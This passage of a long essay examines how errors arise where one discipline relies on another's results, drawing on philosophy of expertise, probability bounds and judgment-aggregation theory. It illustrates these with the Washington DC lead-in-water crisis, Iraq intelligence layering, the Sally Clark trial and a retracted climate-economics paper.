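Nguyen thinks there are other grounds, and starts with how outsiders recognize experts. Outsiders can often judge results even when they cannot judge reasoning. Anybody can test a supposed expert axe-thrower with an axe and a target. Individual aeronautical engineers are harder to assess, but anybody can see that planes seldom crash, which is evidence that the field as a whole is competent. A person who trusts the field can then trust how it ranks its own members.

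For fields that produce nothing an outsider can test, Nguyen uses an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher called indirect calibration. Most people cannot tell good theoretical physics from bad, but they can see that nuclear reactors work. Because nuclear engineers rely on theoretical physics, people who trust the engineers can also trust the physicists. Similarly, if every field that draws on some school of economics began to fail its own tests, outsiders would have a reason to doubt that school without reading any of its work.

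A working aircraft is evidence about the argument behind its design as well as about the engineers, because it depends on the premises, the inferences and the seams all at once. If an important seam were bad, planes would crash. Where people use the same connection between fields thousands of times and can see what happens, success is a kind of end-to-end check, even though nobody has read the whole argument. This is probably the best answer to Millgram's principle. But the record is evidence only for those particular connections. Chemistry and toxicology are both good fields with many successes, which is no evidence that a new report has joined them properly. The city could also easily fail to notice if the report were wrong, because a small change in the number of illnesses would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation.

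Nguyen denies that people should want experts who think as they do. He would not want analytic philosophers in charge of couples therapy or restaurant kitchens, because different subjects call for different ways of thinking. A good delegate may be valuable because they think differently from the person relying on them. He describes writing an article with an expert in game design when neither had time to read the other's literature. Each trusted the other, and both took responsibility for the whole. That sounds like a model for a panel, but it depended on more than trust. The article, he says, came out of a long series of conversations, in which the two presumably found out whether their parts fitted.

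Nguyen regards the problem of defeaters as the most threatening of the three, because a person can find the true expert, trust them for excellent reasons, receive a correct argument, and still apply it where it does not hold. He argues that translation between fields, which Millgram had hoped philosophers could provide, may make matters worse. A clear explanation of another field's method makes people feel they can use it, without giving them the experience to know when not to.

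He would rather borrow a solution from programmers, who divide large programs into modules. A module accepts a few specified inputs and returns a specified output, and the rest of the program cannot access what happens in between. Programmers can then change the inside of one module without breaking the others.

His example is an improved blood test for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the body. The inventor could explain the method to everyone and release the full data from the instrument. Zoologists and doctors would then adapt the test, and could make mistakes in handling the sample, running the machine or processing the numbers. Or the inventor could set up a laboratory. It would tell customers exactly how to collect the blood, then run the test itself and send back a dopamine level with a list of things that might have gone wrong. People would then need to check for defeaters at only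 two points, where the sample goes in and where the result comes out. The inventor could still publish the method for anyone curious, but Nguyen advises a cancer researcher who needs a dopamine level to order the test.

This is the most practical of the proposals, and it does deal with seams, by making them narrower and easier to find. It also suits the city official who understands none of the fields, since anyone who knows each module's inputs and outputs can at least list the seams. Nguyen sees this as a benefit in itself, because people who stop trying to follow the details can see the whole. He does not claim that modules are a guaranteed solution.

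A module cannot ensure that customers draw the right conclusion from its output. For example, dopamine does not pass readily from the blood into the brain, so a psychiatrist who took a low reading in the blood to mean a low level in the brain would be mistaken, however good the laboratory. The inventor could put a warning on the list, but cannot foresee every use.

Modules can also hide what another specialist needs to know. In the water report, the corrosion engineer did what a module is supposed to do, answering the question about how long the pipes would last without mentioning the metal. An engineer who said more than the question required might have saved the city from a bad decision. Narrow interfaces keep people from misusing what they don't understand, but they also leave out incidental details that might help someone notice a defeater.

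Translation can also help when it runs the other way, from the people who use a result to the expert who produced it. Nguyen's worry is about explaining a method to its users. Suppose the toxicologist instead tells the chemist what the concentration figure is for. The chemist doesn't have to practise toxicology, and already knows the conditions under which the figure would mislead. On hearing that somebody plans to treat it as the dose at the tap, the chemist may well object. Explaining the use to an expert who can recognise the defeater takes much less work than teaching the user to recognise every defeater.

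### Should experts have to explain themselves?

The philosopher Heather Douglas has more faith in explanation. In *Resisting the great endarkenment*, Douglas (2018) arranges kinds of expertise by how easily outsiders can see success. Anyone can tell who wins at chess. People can usually judge a dentist or a car mechanic after a while, although luck and other causes make this harder. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, toxicologists and ecologists are at the far end. They study complicated systems, and it may take a very long time to see whether their advice worked. The city's panel includes two of these four professions.

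Douglas holds that experts of this last kind must be able to explain their judgements to non-experts. They need not lay out all the evidence, but they should be able to say why they hold their views and, if pressed, why they reject the alternatives. She adds that explaining things simply often clarifies an expert's own reasoning. She concedes that many pundits are fluent without being expert, but thinks they can be recognised by how they respond to criticism and new evidence.

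Millgram doubts that explanations let outsiders judge the work in every field. He once asked a painter about the thinking behind certain canvases that had struck him as philosophically clever, and the painter, who thought in images, could say almost nothing about it. Even in philosophy, where explaining oneself is part of the job, the explanation does not let outsiders judge the result. A bright class will keep raising objections to an argument until the teacher stops them, and it takes long experience to tell the fatal objections from the irrelevant ones.

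That is a good objection to using explanation to test whether somebody is an expert, but it matters less for checking an argument. A panel needs somebody to say aloud, "we took the dose from the concentration at the works", while the chemist is in the room, but it does not need the economist to rank objections to the toxicology. Douglas wants explanations mainly so that people can decide whom to trust, but they may also reveal an assumption made where two disciplines meet. Experiments on panels could show whether this happens often.

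Millgram also has doubts about Nguyen's indirect calibration. Most work draws on many fields, so when something fails, it may be unclear which field caused the failure. It is no easier to tell which field was responsible for a success. Reactors work, but this hardly shows that string theory is sound, and people who are not physicists probably don't know which parts of physics the engineers used.

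Millgram suggests looking at the whole network of fields. Each field chooses which others to take results from, and the results change a little on the way, because specialists simplify them for outsiders. He compares this to light bending as it passes from air into water. The network is in what he calls refractive equilibrium when no field decides that it would do better to take its results from different fields. If several fields run into similar trouble, an investigator can trace their sources back to the nearest one they have in common, and examine both its methods and how it presents its results to other fields. If toxicologists, fish farmers and brewers all kept running into errors when they used water chemists' figures, the chemistry might be at fault, or the chemists might have done good work but reported the wrong quantity for these users.

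Unlike most of the other proposals, this one addresses the exchange of results between fields. But it corrects habits only after they have caused enough trouble for people to see a pattern, and a report that combines five fields in a new way has no such history. The network could also be in equilibrium and still be wrong, if everyone is content with a supplier whose results they all misread in the same way. Millgram presents the idea as something philosophers still need to work out.

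### People who know two fields

The most direct remedy is to find somebody who understands both of the disciplines that meet at a given point in the argument. According to Nguyen, Millgram suggests training people in two fields. Lumsden and Ulatowski think Millgram, who writes mainly about people who move from one speciality to another, should give more weight to people who have several at once.

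Nguyen objects that doctorates in both physics and chemistry help only the person who holds them. Once that person leaves, the other specialists have the same problem as before. This is a fair point about science in general, where people use results from other fields every day. It is less serious for a city with one report that has four points where one discipline relies on another, because the city needs the right people for perhaps a week. The greater difficulty is that people with the required combinations of training may not exist. Universities have reason to train people in combinations that are often needed, such as aeronautics and the chemistry of jet fuel, but little reason to do so for a combination that is needed once.

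Checking an argument that crosses into another field may not require a second doctorate. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently with those who do. They and their colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, in which a judge who has a particular ability puts written questions to two hidden people, one who shares the ability and one who only pretends to. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch were bad at passing as people who have it.

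Collins, who had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, also took the test. He and one of the physicists answered the same seven questions. Nine researchers in the field read the answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

These results make it credible that someone can learn to follow a second field closely without practising it. A toxicologist who could talk to water chemists at this level would be in a good position to ask where a figure came from. But the judges were only trying to spot an impostor, and someone who can answer as an insider would may still fail to notice that an insider's result does not apply to the case at hand. Douglas observes that even this level of expertise is hard to acquire, and that it is difficult to have the right mixture of people ready when the problems keep changing.

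People often give opinions on subjects they have not learned. In a 2019 article, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges a question in another where they lack expertise. He focuses especially on questions that belong to several fields, because a specialist can trespass there while feeling that the question falls within their own field. He advises experts to be much more modest about such questions.

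*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) retells such a case from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. Eight experts from different disciplines proposed eight solutions to malnutrition in Cali, Colombia. The nutritionists looked for the best diet that people could buy at current prices, but the region did not grow enough food to feed everyone. The agronomists set out to increase the harvest and its protein content, but in some villages children stayed malnourished because intestinal parasites gave them diarrhoea. Each group had stated the problem in its own vocabulary. An agronomist can answer "How can we grow more protein?" without leaving agronomy, but that question leaves out the parasites.

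Ballantyne's kind of modesty would stop the agronomists from announcing that they had solved malnutrition, but it would not get anyone to look for parasites. It can even do harm where disciplines meet. The step from a concentration to a dose lies partly outside everyone's field, so a panel of modest experts might all decline to comment on it. It would be better if they said they were declining. If each of the five specialists had to list the steps their signature covered, the city would at least learn that nobody had vouched for that step.

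## If every specialist approves a part, how likely is the whole to be right?

Suppose each of the five specialists on the city's panel has approved their own fragment of the water report, and an approved fragment is right 95% of the time. If mistakes in different fragments are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one in four such reports would contain at least one wrong fragment that a competent person had approved.

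The 77% figure is wrong if the mistakes are not independent, but a rule associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams gives a minimum that holds either way. Adams and Levine define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Patrick Suppes proved this first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). If five premises each have an uncertainty of 5%, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 25%, so it is at least 75% likely to be true.

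Among a hundred such reports, five would have bad chemistry, five would have bad toxicology, and so on for the other fields. If no report has more than one fault, 25 are faulty and 75 are sound, which is the worst case Adams's rule allows. If the faults fall at random, a few reports have two or more, so only about 23 are faulty. If the same five reports have all the faults, the other 95 are sound.

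But the five fragments do not make a valid argument without the four seams between them. Applying the rule means writing out each seam as a premise, such as "the concentration at the treatment works is the dose that people swallow". Nobody has examined these premises, so suppose each is 90% likely to be right. The chance that all nine steps hold then falls to about 51% if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 35%.

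| How likely each step is to be right | All steps right, if independent | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments 95%, seams ignored | 77% | 75% |
| Fragments 95%, seams 90% | 51% | 35% |
| Fragments 99%, seams 90% | 62% | 55% |
| Fragments 95%, seams 99% | 74% | 71% |

With these numbers, the city would gain more from checking the four seams than from having the five specialists recheck their own work. The whole chain is as reliable as its weakest link, here 90%, only if all the faults fall in the same few reports, though people sometimes score chains this way regardless.

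### How seriously to take the numbers

These percentages are illustrations, but a 5% error rate for a fragment is not absurd, since it falls between two published rates of error in scientific work. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. That is a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The paper also cites a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. The 90% for a seam is a guess, and the four seams surely differ. Applying results from laboratory animals to people is probably riskier than putting one price on every illness.

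How we count the steps is also partly arbitrary, and dividing a fragment into more steps doesn't make it less reliable. If the chemistry as a whole is 95% likely to be right and we divide it into ten steps, those steps must average about 99.5%. Giving each step 95% instead would wrongly reduce the chemistry to about 60%. So an argument isn't doubtful just because it is long. The water report's probability of being right falls so much in the second row of the table because the seams are extra premises that the specialists' 95% didn't cover.

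Multiplying the chances that each step is right gives the exact chance that the whole argument is right, if each figure is the chance that a step is right *given that the earlier steps are right*. The steps don't have to be independent. Ord and colleagues apply this method to an argument made up of a theory, a model based on the theory, and calculations with the model. They multiply the chance that the theory is adequate by the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and then by the chance that the calculations are correct. They assume that this last chance doesn't depend on whether the theory and model are adequate.

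They write "adequate" because a theory or model can be slightly wrong and still be precise enough for its purpose. A climate model that predicts only global temperature may be adequate for some questions, but not for predicting how climate change will affect people's well-being, which depends on local temperature and rainfall. Similarly, a concentration figure from the chemist on the city's panel may be adequate for comparing two disinfectants but not for working out a dose, so the chemist cannot really say how likely the fragment is to be adequate without knowing what the toxicologist will do with it.

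### A faulty argument can have a true conclusion

If there is a 51% chance that every step in the report is right, the chance that the city should change its disinfectant could be higher, because the conclusion can be right even if a step is wrong. The report might overstate the number of illnesses by a tenth, and the benefits might still exceed the costs. Two mistakes might cancel out. The change might also be a good idea for a reason that isn't in the report.

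Ord and colleagues give a formula that separates the two questions. If X is the claim and A is the statement that the argument for it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that changing the disinfectant is certainly right if the argument is sound, and right a third of the time if the argument has a fault. The probability that the city should make the change is then 51% plus a third of 49%, or about 67%. The second term can't be negative, so the advice is at least as likely to be right as the argument is to be sound.

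Ord and colleagues devised the formula for reports that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low, where it makes a much larger difference. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already so close to zero, almost any other value is higher, even though a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported.

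So the points where fields meet matter most when the conclusion of a multidisciplinary argument is stated as nearly certain. If the water report said that the alternative disinfectant had a one-in-a-billion chance of poisoning anybody, the city would learn very little from that number. It would mainly need to know how often arguments of that kind go wrong.

### Adding up converging evidence

Suppose the city had both the laboratory work and the comparison of illness rates between cities, that either would be enough to establish the count of illnesses, and that each is 95% likely to be right. A refined version of Adams's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, gives less weight to a premise that the conclusion could do without. Here each source counts for half, so together they contribute 2.5% plus 2.5%, or 5%, the same uncertainty as one source alone. The second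 source guarantees no improvement if both might be wrong together, but if their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 400 times.

Most evidence does not establish a claim by itself but makes it more likely, and the easiest way to add up evidence of this kind is with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4 if it is four times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false. Starting from 10%, independent lines of this strength have the following effect:

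| Independent lines of evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Together, the three lines of argument make the claim fairly safe, though none of them alone makes it more likely than not. If one proves worthless, the probability that the claim is true falls to 64%.

Now suppose that two of the three lines come from the same health survey. An epidemiologist has found more stomach illness in cities with the present disinfectant, and an economist has found more sick leave there. If the survey happened to reach unusually ill people in those cities, both findings are wrong for the same reason. If the two lines overlap completely, they count as one, and the probability is 64% rather than 88%. If they overlap only partly, so that the second multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4, the probability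 is 78%.

Neither specialist has made a mistake. The epidemiologist can vouch for the first finding and the economist for the second, but neither field covers whether the two findings are independent, which is a question about the whole argument. Either specialist could answer it quickly by looking at the other's sources, if somebody asked. At the trial of Sally Clark in England, a prosecution witness treated two infant deaths in one family as independent events. Everybody could see that those deaths had a family in common, whereas a survey shared by two findings may appear only in a footnote.

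Shared sources of error have opposite effects on the two kinds of argument. If each step in a chain has a fixed chance of being wrong, the whole chain is more likely to be right when mistakes occur together, because more reports then contain no mistakes. A convergent argument is less likely to be right, because each line of evidence is there in case the others fail. A city that assumes errors are independent will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about a chain and too confident about converging evidence.

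### Accepting every premise and rejecting the conclusion

So far, one person has judged each part. When several people judge every part and vote, the group can contradict itself even if each member is consistent. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges see the case as follows.

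| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. Yet majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The court can escape it by *conclusion-based* voting, in which the judges vote only on liability and the defendant is found not liable. It can also use *premise-based* voting, in which the judges vote on the two premises and the court applies the law to the results, which makes the defendant liable.

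In a more extreme example of theirs, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the device works and the third that they can afford the loss. Each premise therefore wins by two votes to one, even though all three workers reject the conclusion that they should buy the device.

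A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats every question the same way. Premise-based voting gives up the last condition, because it settles some questions by a vote and others by deduction.

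It is unclear how often the two procedures would give different results in practice. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* reports that they do so a quarter of the time when there are two premises, the group is large and every combination of opinions is equally likely. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and List does not treat the figure as a prediction.

### One premise per specialist

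The judges all vote on everything, which the members of the city's panel cannot sensibly do. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes a version that suits the panel better, the *distributed* premise-based procedure. The group divides into subgroups of specialists, each subgroup votes on only one premise, and the group deduces the conclusion from the results.

List's example is a committee on air pollution in a big city. The first premise, a matter of air measurement, is that the average level of fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The second, a matter of human physiology, is that if the level exceeds 50, residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease. The conclusion is that residents have that higher risk.

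The case for dividing the work this way is that people are usually better at judging a part than the whole. Someone who is right about each of two premises 65% of the time, independently, will recognise that both are true only 42% of the time. If all the voters are like this, a larger group makes a vote on the conclusion worse, because a majority will almost certainly reject it even when it is true. This happens whenever individual reliability is below 71% with two premises, or below 87% with five. Voting on each premise separately works better as the group grows, because a majority of people who are each right more often than not is more reliable than any one of them.

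An invented calculation shows what this could mean for the city's panel. Suppose each specialist judges their own fragment correctly 95% of the time and each of the other four 75% of the time, and that the conclusion is true exactly when all five fragments are. If all five are right, a panel in which each specialist decides only their own fragment accepts the conclusion 77% of the time. (This 77% is the chance of approving a sound argument, which is a different quantity from the earlier 77%.) If the same five people vote on the conclusion instead, they accept it only 16% of the time. If exactly one fragment is wrong, the panel that divides the work still accepts the conclusion 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the vote on the conclusion, mainly because that vote rejects most arguments, whether sound or not.

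One drawback of dividing up the work is that fewer people judge each premise. List compares the distributed procedure with one in which everybody votes on every premise, and finds that a modest gain in skill is often enough to make up for the smaller numbers. With 50 people, two premises and an initial reliability of 60%, specialists need a reliability of only about 64%, but with 52 people, four premises and an initial reliability of 75%, they need about 91%.

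Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, distinguish between reaching the truth and reaching it for the right reasons. Voting on the premises is always better for reaching the truth for the right reasons. A majority that is right about both premises is also right about each, but different majorities can be right about each premise even when no majority is right about both. Voting on the conclusion can still be better for reaching the truth, whatever the reasons, when the voters are few, not very competent, or judging a conclusion that was unlikely to begin with. Their mistakes then often lead them to a "no" that happens to be correct. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, likewise found that small groups of low competence accept the conclusion too often when they vote on premises, because a majority for a premise can form by chance.

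Premise-based voting also does badly when experts can tell that something is wrong but not where. List's example is a panel judging whether a space shuttle is safe to fly. Suppose the panel has nine engineers and the shuttle has three main components. Six engineers think there is a dangerous fault, but a different pair blames each component. Each component then passes by seven votes to two, and the panel declares the shuttle safe. If the engineers had voted on the conclusion, they would have grounded it by six votes to three. The physicists who disbelieved Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments without finding the mistake were in a similar position, and votes on individual steps alone would not have recorded their disbelief.

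The distributed procedure therefore beats a vote on the conclusion when specialists judge the premises in their own fields well, their errors are largely independent, people are much less reliable about the whole argument than about its parts, and anyone who suspects a fault can usually say which premise contains it.

### The step that nobody votes on

All these calculations also assume that the conclusion is true if and only if every premise is true, which the city cannot take for granted. The group does not have to judge whether the conclusion follows, because existing rules already settle that. The judges apply the law of contract, and the city council that Hartmann and colleagues imagine applies a funding rule, under which a new harbour qualifies for public money if there is demand for it and a nearby marine reserve would not suffer badly. But nobody has laid down a rule that the concentration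 at a treatment works equals the dose that people swallow.

List notes in a footnote to the pollution example that the two premises do not always settle the conclusion, so the committee may have to strengthen them. If the particle level is below 50, for instance, residents might still have a higher risk of disease for some other reason. A less obvious gap is that air monitors measure the air around them, while the risk depends on the air people breathe, much of it indoors. The second premise includes the link between the two, and List assigns that premise to people who understand physiology. They may know what fine particles do to lungs without knowing how many get into people's homes.

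A group can also vote on how the premises bear on the conclusion. List says that people may disagree about this, and his general model lets a group judge it like any other statement. Such a vote makes the link explicit, which helps, but it is useful only if some of the voters are competent to judge the link. Voting on the link also does not remove the dilemma. In a later model, Miller let individuals reason from premises to conclusions in different ways, and found that only a kind of unanimity rule could guarantee that a group's decision would agree with its reasons, and only for a small class of ways of reasoning.

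Suppose the city hired enough chemists, toxicologists, epidemiologists, engineers and economists to make a majority in each field practically certain to be right. In List's model, the group would then be practically certain to be right about the conclusion too. But none of these specialists votes on the four seams in the water report, so hiring more of them would not make the seams more likely to hold. If each seam is still only 90% likely to hold and the seams are independent, the whole argument has a 66% chance of being sound. If they are not independent, Adams's rule guarantees only that the chance is at least 60%.

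## What goes wrong where one field's result is used in another?

The points where one field uses another's result can fail in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault can easily miss another. Giving each point the same 90% chance of being sound ignores these differences. Official inquiries and published critiques describe several failures in enough detail to show what the specialists had approved, which step they left unchecked and who eventually noticed.

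### A fact from the field next door

In the invented water report, the new disinfectant draws metal out of the city's older pipes. Washington, DC, had a similar problem. On 1 November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the capital's water, switched from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, to keep the water disinfected on its way to homes. It made the switch to meet new federal limits on disinfection by-products. Chloramine forms fewer of these, so the change made sense for that purpose. But lead levels in the tap water then rose sharply.

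*Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), a study of the causes commissioned by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the chemistry in detail. About 23,000 of the city's 120,000 service lines, the pipes that connect a building to the main, were lead. A crust of lead compounds forms inside such a pipe, and how much lead gets into the water depends on which compounds they are. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised the chlorine level to control bacteria, which probably turned much of the crust into lead dioxide, a compound that hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so after the switch the crust probably changed into more soluble compounds, which release the most lead when the water's pH is low. Washington's pH varied with the seasons, from about 8.9 down to 7.0. The extra chlorine seems to have protected people from lead, though nobody had added it for that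 purpose.

Each decision about corrosion also had its reasons. A 1998 study found that keeping the pH at 8.5 all year would deposit too much calcium carbonate. In February 2000 EPA chose pH adjustment as the city's corrosion treatment, and it later let the minimum pH in the distribution system fall from 7.7 to 7.0. The federal lead rule assumed that the crust consisted of the more soluble compounds, but Washington's low readings in the 1990s were probably due in large part to lead dioxide. Those readings therefore applied to water with plenty of chlorine, and it was a mistake to rely on them for water with chloramine.

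Corrosion specialists already knew that this step could fail. EPA's *Microbial and Disinfection Byproduct Rules Simultaneous Compliance Guidance Manual* (1999), published 15 months before the switch, warned that a new disinfectant can change the water's oxidising power and so the rate at which lead corrodes. It advised utilities to study the effect on lead before adopting any measure against by-products.

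The manual also describes an unnamed utility with a similar problem. To reduce by-products, it had changed the chemical that makes particles clump together so that filters can remove them. In one suburb it supplied, the lead level exceeded by one tap in ten rose from 7 parts per billion in 1995 to 46 in 1997. This surprised the operators, because the corrosion inhibitor they were adding had worked well before. A literature search suggested that the new chemical had upset the balance of chloride and sulfate in the water and stopped the inhibitor from working.

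Yet the Aqueduct's manager told The Washington Times (2004) that "Nothing in the literature indicated it would happen." Both accounts can be partly right. The manual's warning about disinfectants was general, and the conventional understanding of lead in water left out lead dioxide. Specialists in the neighbouring field knew that a new disinfectant might matter, but probably not how much in these pipes.

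GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005) that the Aqueduct was responsible both for treating the water and for controlling its corrosiveness. A separate body, the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA), delivered the water and tested it at the tap, and EPA oversaw both. A gap in responsibilities therefore doesn't explain what happened either. One organisation can be responsible for two related tasks and still not properly examine how they affect each other. Priorities may have contributed. Participants at EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Workshop 1* (2004) said that the guidance on meeting several water rules at once seemed to rank the lead rule last.

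Tap tests should have revealed the problem within a year. Federal rules require action if more than one sample in ten contains over 15 micrograms of lead per litre. But EPA had cut the required tests to 50 homes once a year because earlier readings had been low, and WASA then left some samples out of its calculation.

| Testing period | Level that one sample in ten exceeded (micrograms per litre) | Samples above 15 |
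|---|---|---|
| July–September 1999 | 12 | 5% |
| July 2000–June 2001, as first reported | 8 | 8% |
| July 2000–June 2001, with all samples | 36 | 17% |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 75 | 49% |
| January–June 2003 | 40 | 26% |
| July–December 2003 | 63 | 32% |

EPA did not correct the 2000–01 figure until 2004. So an ordinary mistake within one fragment, the testing, helped hide a fault between two others. The public learned of the problem in January 2004, when local media reported that WASA had found high lead levels in more than 4,000 homes the previous summer.

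By then the search for a cause was under way. EPA had begun looking for an independent corrosion expert in spring 2003, according to its action plan (EPA, 2004). Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech, who studied the problem, brought samples to the 2004 workshop. Much less lead dissolved with chlorine, even in acidic water, whereas the lead stayed dissolved with chloramine. Other researchers found lead dioxide inside pipes from the city.

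In April 2004 the Aqueduct went back to chlorine for about five weeks, which served as a test on the whole system. WASA (2004) reported that customers' samples from those weeks pointed to chloramine as the main cause. In August the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate to control corrosion. Another 1998 study had recommended a phosphate treatment if the Aqueduct decided to use an inhibitor.

### Doubts that get left behind

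Millgram worried that people lose track of the standard of evidence behind a result when it passes from one field to another. Something similar happened in US intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported on what had gone wrong with the intelligence agencies' joint 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* quotes the committee's finding that analysts had built on earlier assessments "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", a practice called *layering*.

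Overconfidence can build up quickly when analysts treat each other's uncertain conclusions as settled. Suppose one analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes a certain chemical. A second takes this as settled and judges it 80% likely that the chemical is for weapons. A third takes that as settled and judges it 80% likely that the weapons are ready for use. Each analyst has judged their own step correctly, but the last report gives a probability of 80% when the evidence for the whole chain supports only about 51%.

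Layering can happen among analysts with the same training, but the dispute about aluminium tubes is closer to a fault between specialisms. The agencies had agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons programme. Early in 2001, they learned that it planned to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes from Hong Kong. The New York Times explains that the tubes were made of an extremely hard alloy, which made them potentially suitable for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The joint estimate concluded that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

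The metallurgy supported the claim that the tubes might work in a centrifuge. Concluding that Iraq was buying them for centrifuges also required considering their other uses, which takes knowledge of conventional weapons as well as of uranium enrichment. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did consider other uses, and both believed that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, administration officials played down this dissent in the run-up to the war. The Senate committee later concluded that the information available to the agencies had pointed to rockets.

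So people were responsible for that step, and they had found the fault before the war. The failure came at the next step, when officials used the conclusion without the objections to it. The city in the water report could make the same mistake. Suppose its toxicologist signs with a note that the dose is doubtful, but the economist's summary records only that the toxicologist signed. The city would then be no better off, even though the panel had done its job.

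### An assumption that belongs to nobody

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two infant sons. The medical evidence was disputed. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified for the prosecution that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like Clark's was one in 73 million. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby.

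According to CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, Meadow got the number by treating the two deaths as independent and squaring the chance of one such death. That chance was about one in 8,500 for a baby in a family like the Clarks, with no known risk factors.

The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called this approach "in general, statistically invalid". According to Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark*, the society said that it would be valid only if cot deaths arose independently within families, which would need to be established from data. The society thought dependence much more plausible, because a family may have unidentified genetic or environmental risks that would make a second death more likely after a first.

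Research on cot deaths supplied the frequency of a single death, and a paediatrician can explain what cot death is and how doctors recognise it. Multiplying the frequencies of two deaths gives the chance of both only if the deaths are independent. This assumption is easy to overlook, perhaps because it looks like part of the multiplication, but it is a claim about families. It requires data on how often a second baby dies after a first, which neither clinical experience nor the rate of single deaths provides.

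If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, the figure would be about one in 7 million instead of one in 73 million. That would still sound damning, but two murders of infants by the same mother are also extremely rare. The jury needed to compare the two explanations, because the rarity of one could not settle the matter. The philosopher Neven Sesardic disputes the statisticians' account as well, and finds their advice problematic in each of its three inferential steps, so the correction from statistics also needed checking.

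Stephen Watkins, who worked in a neighbouring field as a director of public health, pointed out the error in the *British Medical Journal* within about two months of the verdict. His editorial, *Conviction by mathematical error?*, also records that the jury had split 10 to 2. But an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2000, and the Royal Statistical Society was still objecting to the error in January 2002, in its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor*. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003. Nobody can say how much the figure had swayed the jury, though many people thought it had a large influence.

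A recent dispute about the cost of climate change also concerned independence. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published a paper in *Nature* that combined climate data with economic data from regions around the world. According to Fergana News, a Central Asian outlet, they estimated that warming would cut global output by 19% by 2050 and 62% by 2100 compared with a world without warming, about three times as much as earlier estimates.

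*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In one, researchers at Stanford University found that errors in the data for Uzbekistan had greatly inflated the worldwide estimate. The other, *Matters Arising*, concerned spatial correlation. Neighbouring regions share weather and often markets, so a hundred of them do not provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence. An analysis that doesn't fully allow for this will make its estimates look more certain than they are. *Matters Arising* corrected for it and found that the results were no longer statistically significant.

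The authors retracted the paper in December 2025, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where they work, announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). In a statement through the institute, they said they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected both the data and the method. They maintained that their qualitative conclusions, including that climate change substantially affects productivity, agree with the wider literature. Retraction Watch reports that they planned to submit a revised version for peer review.

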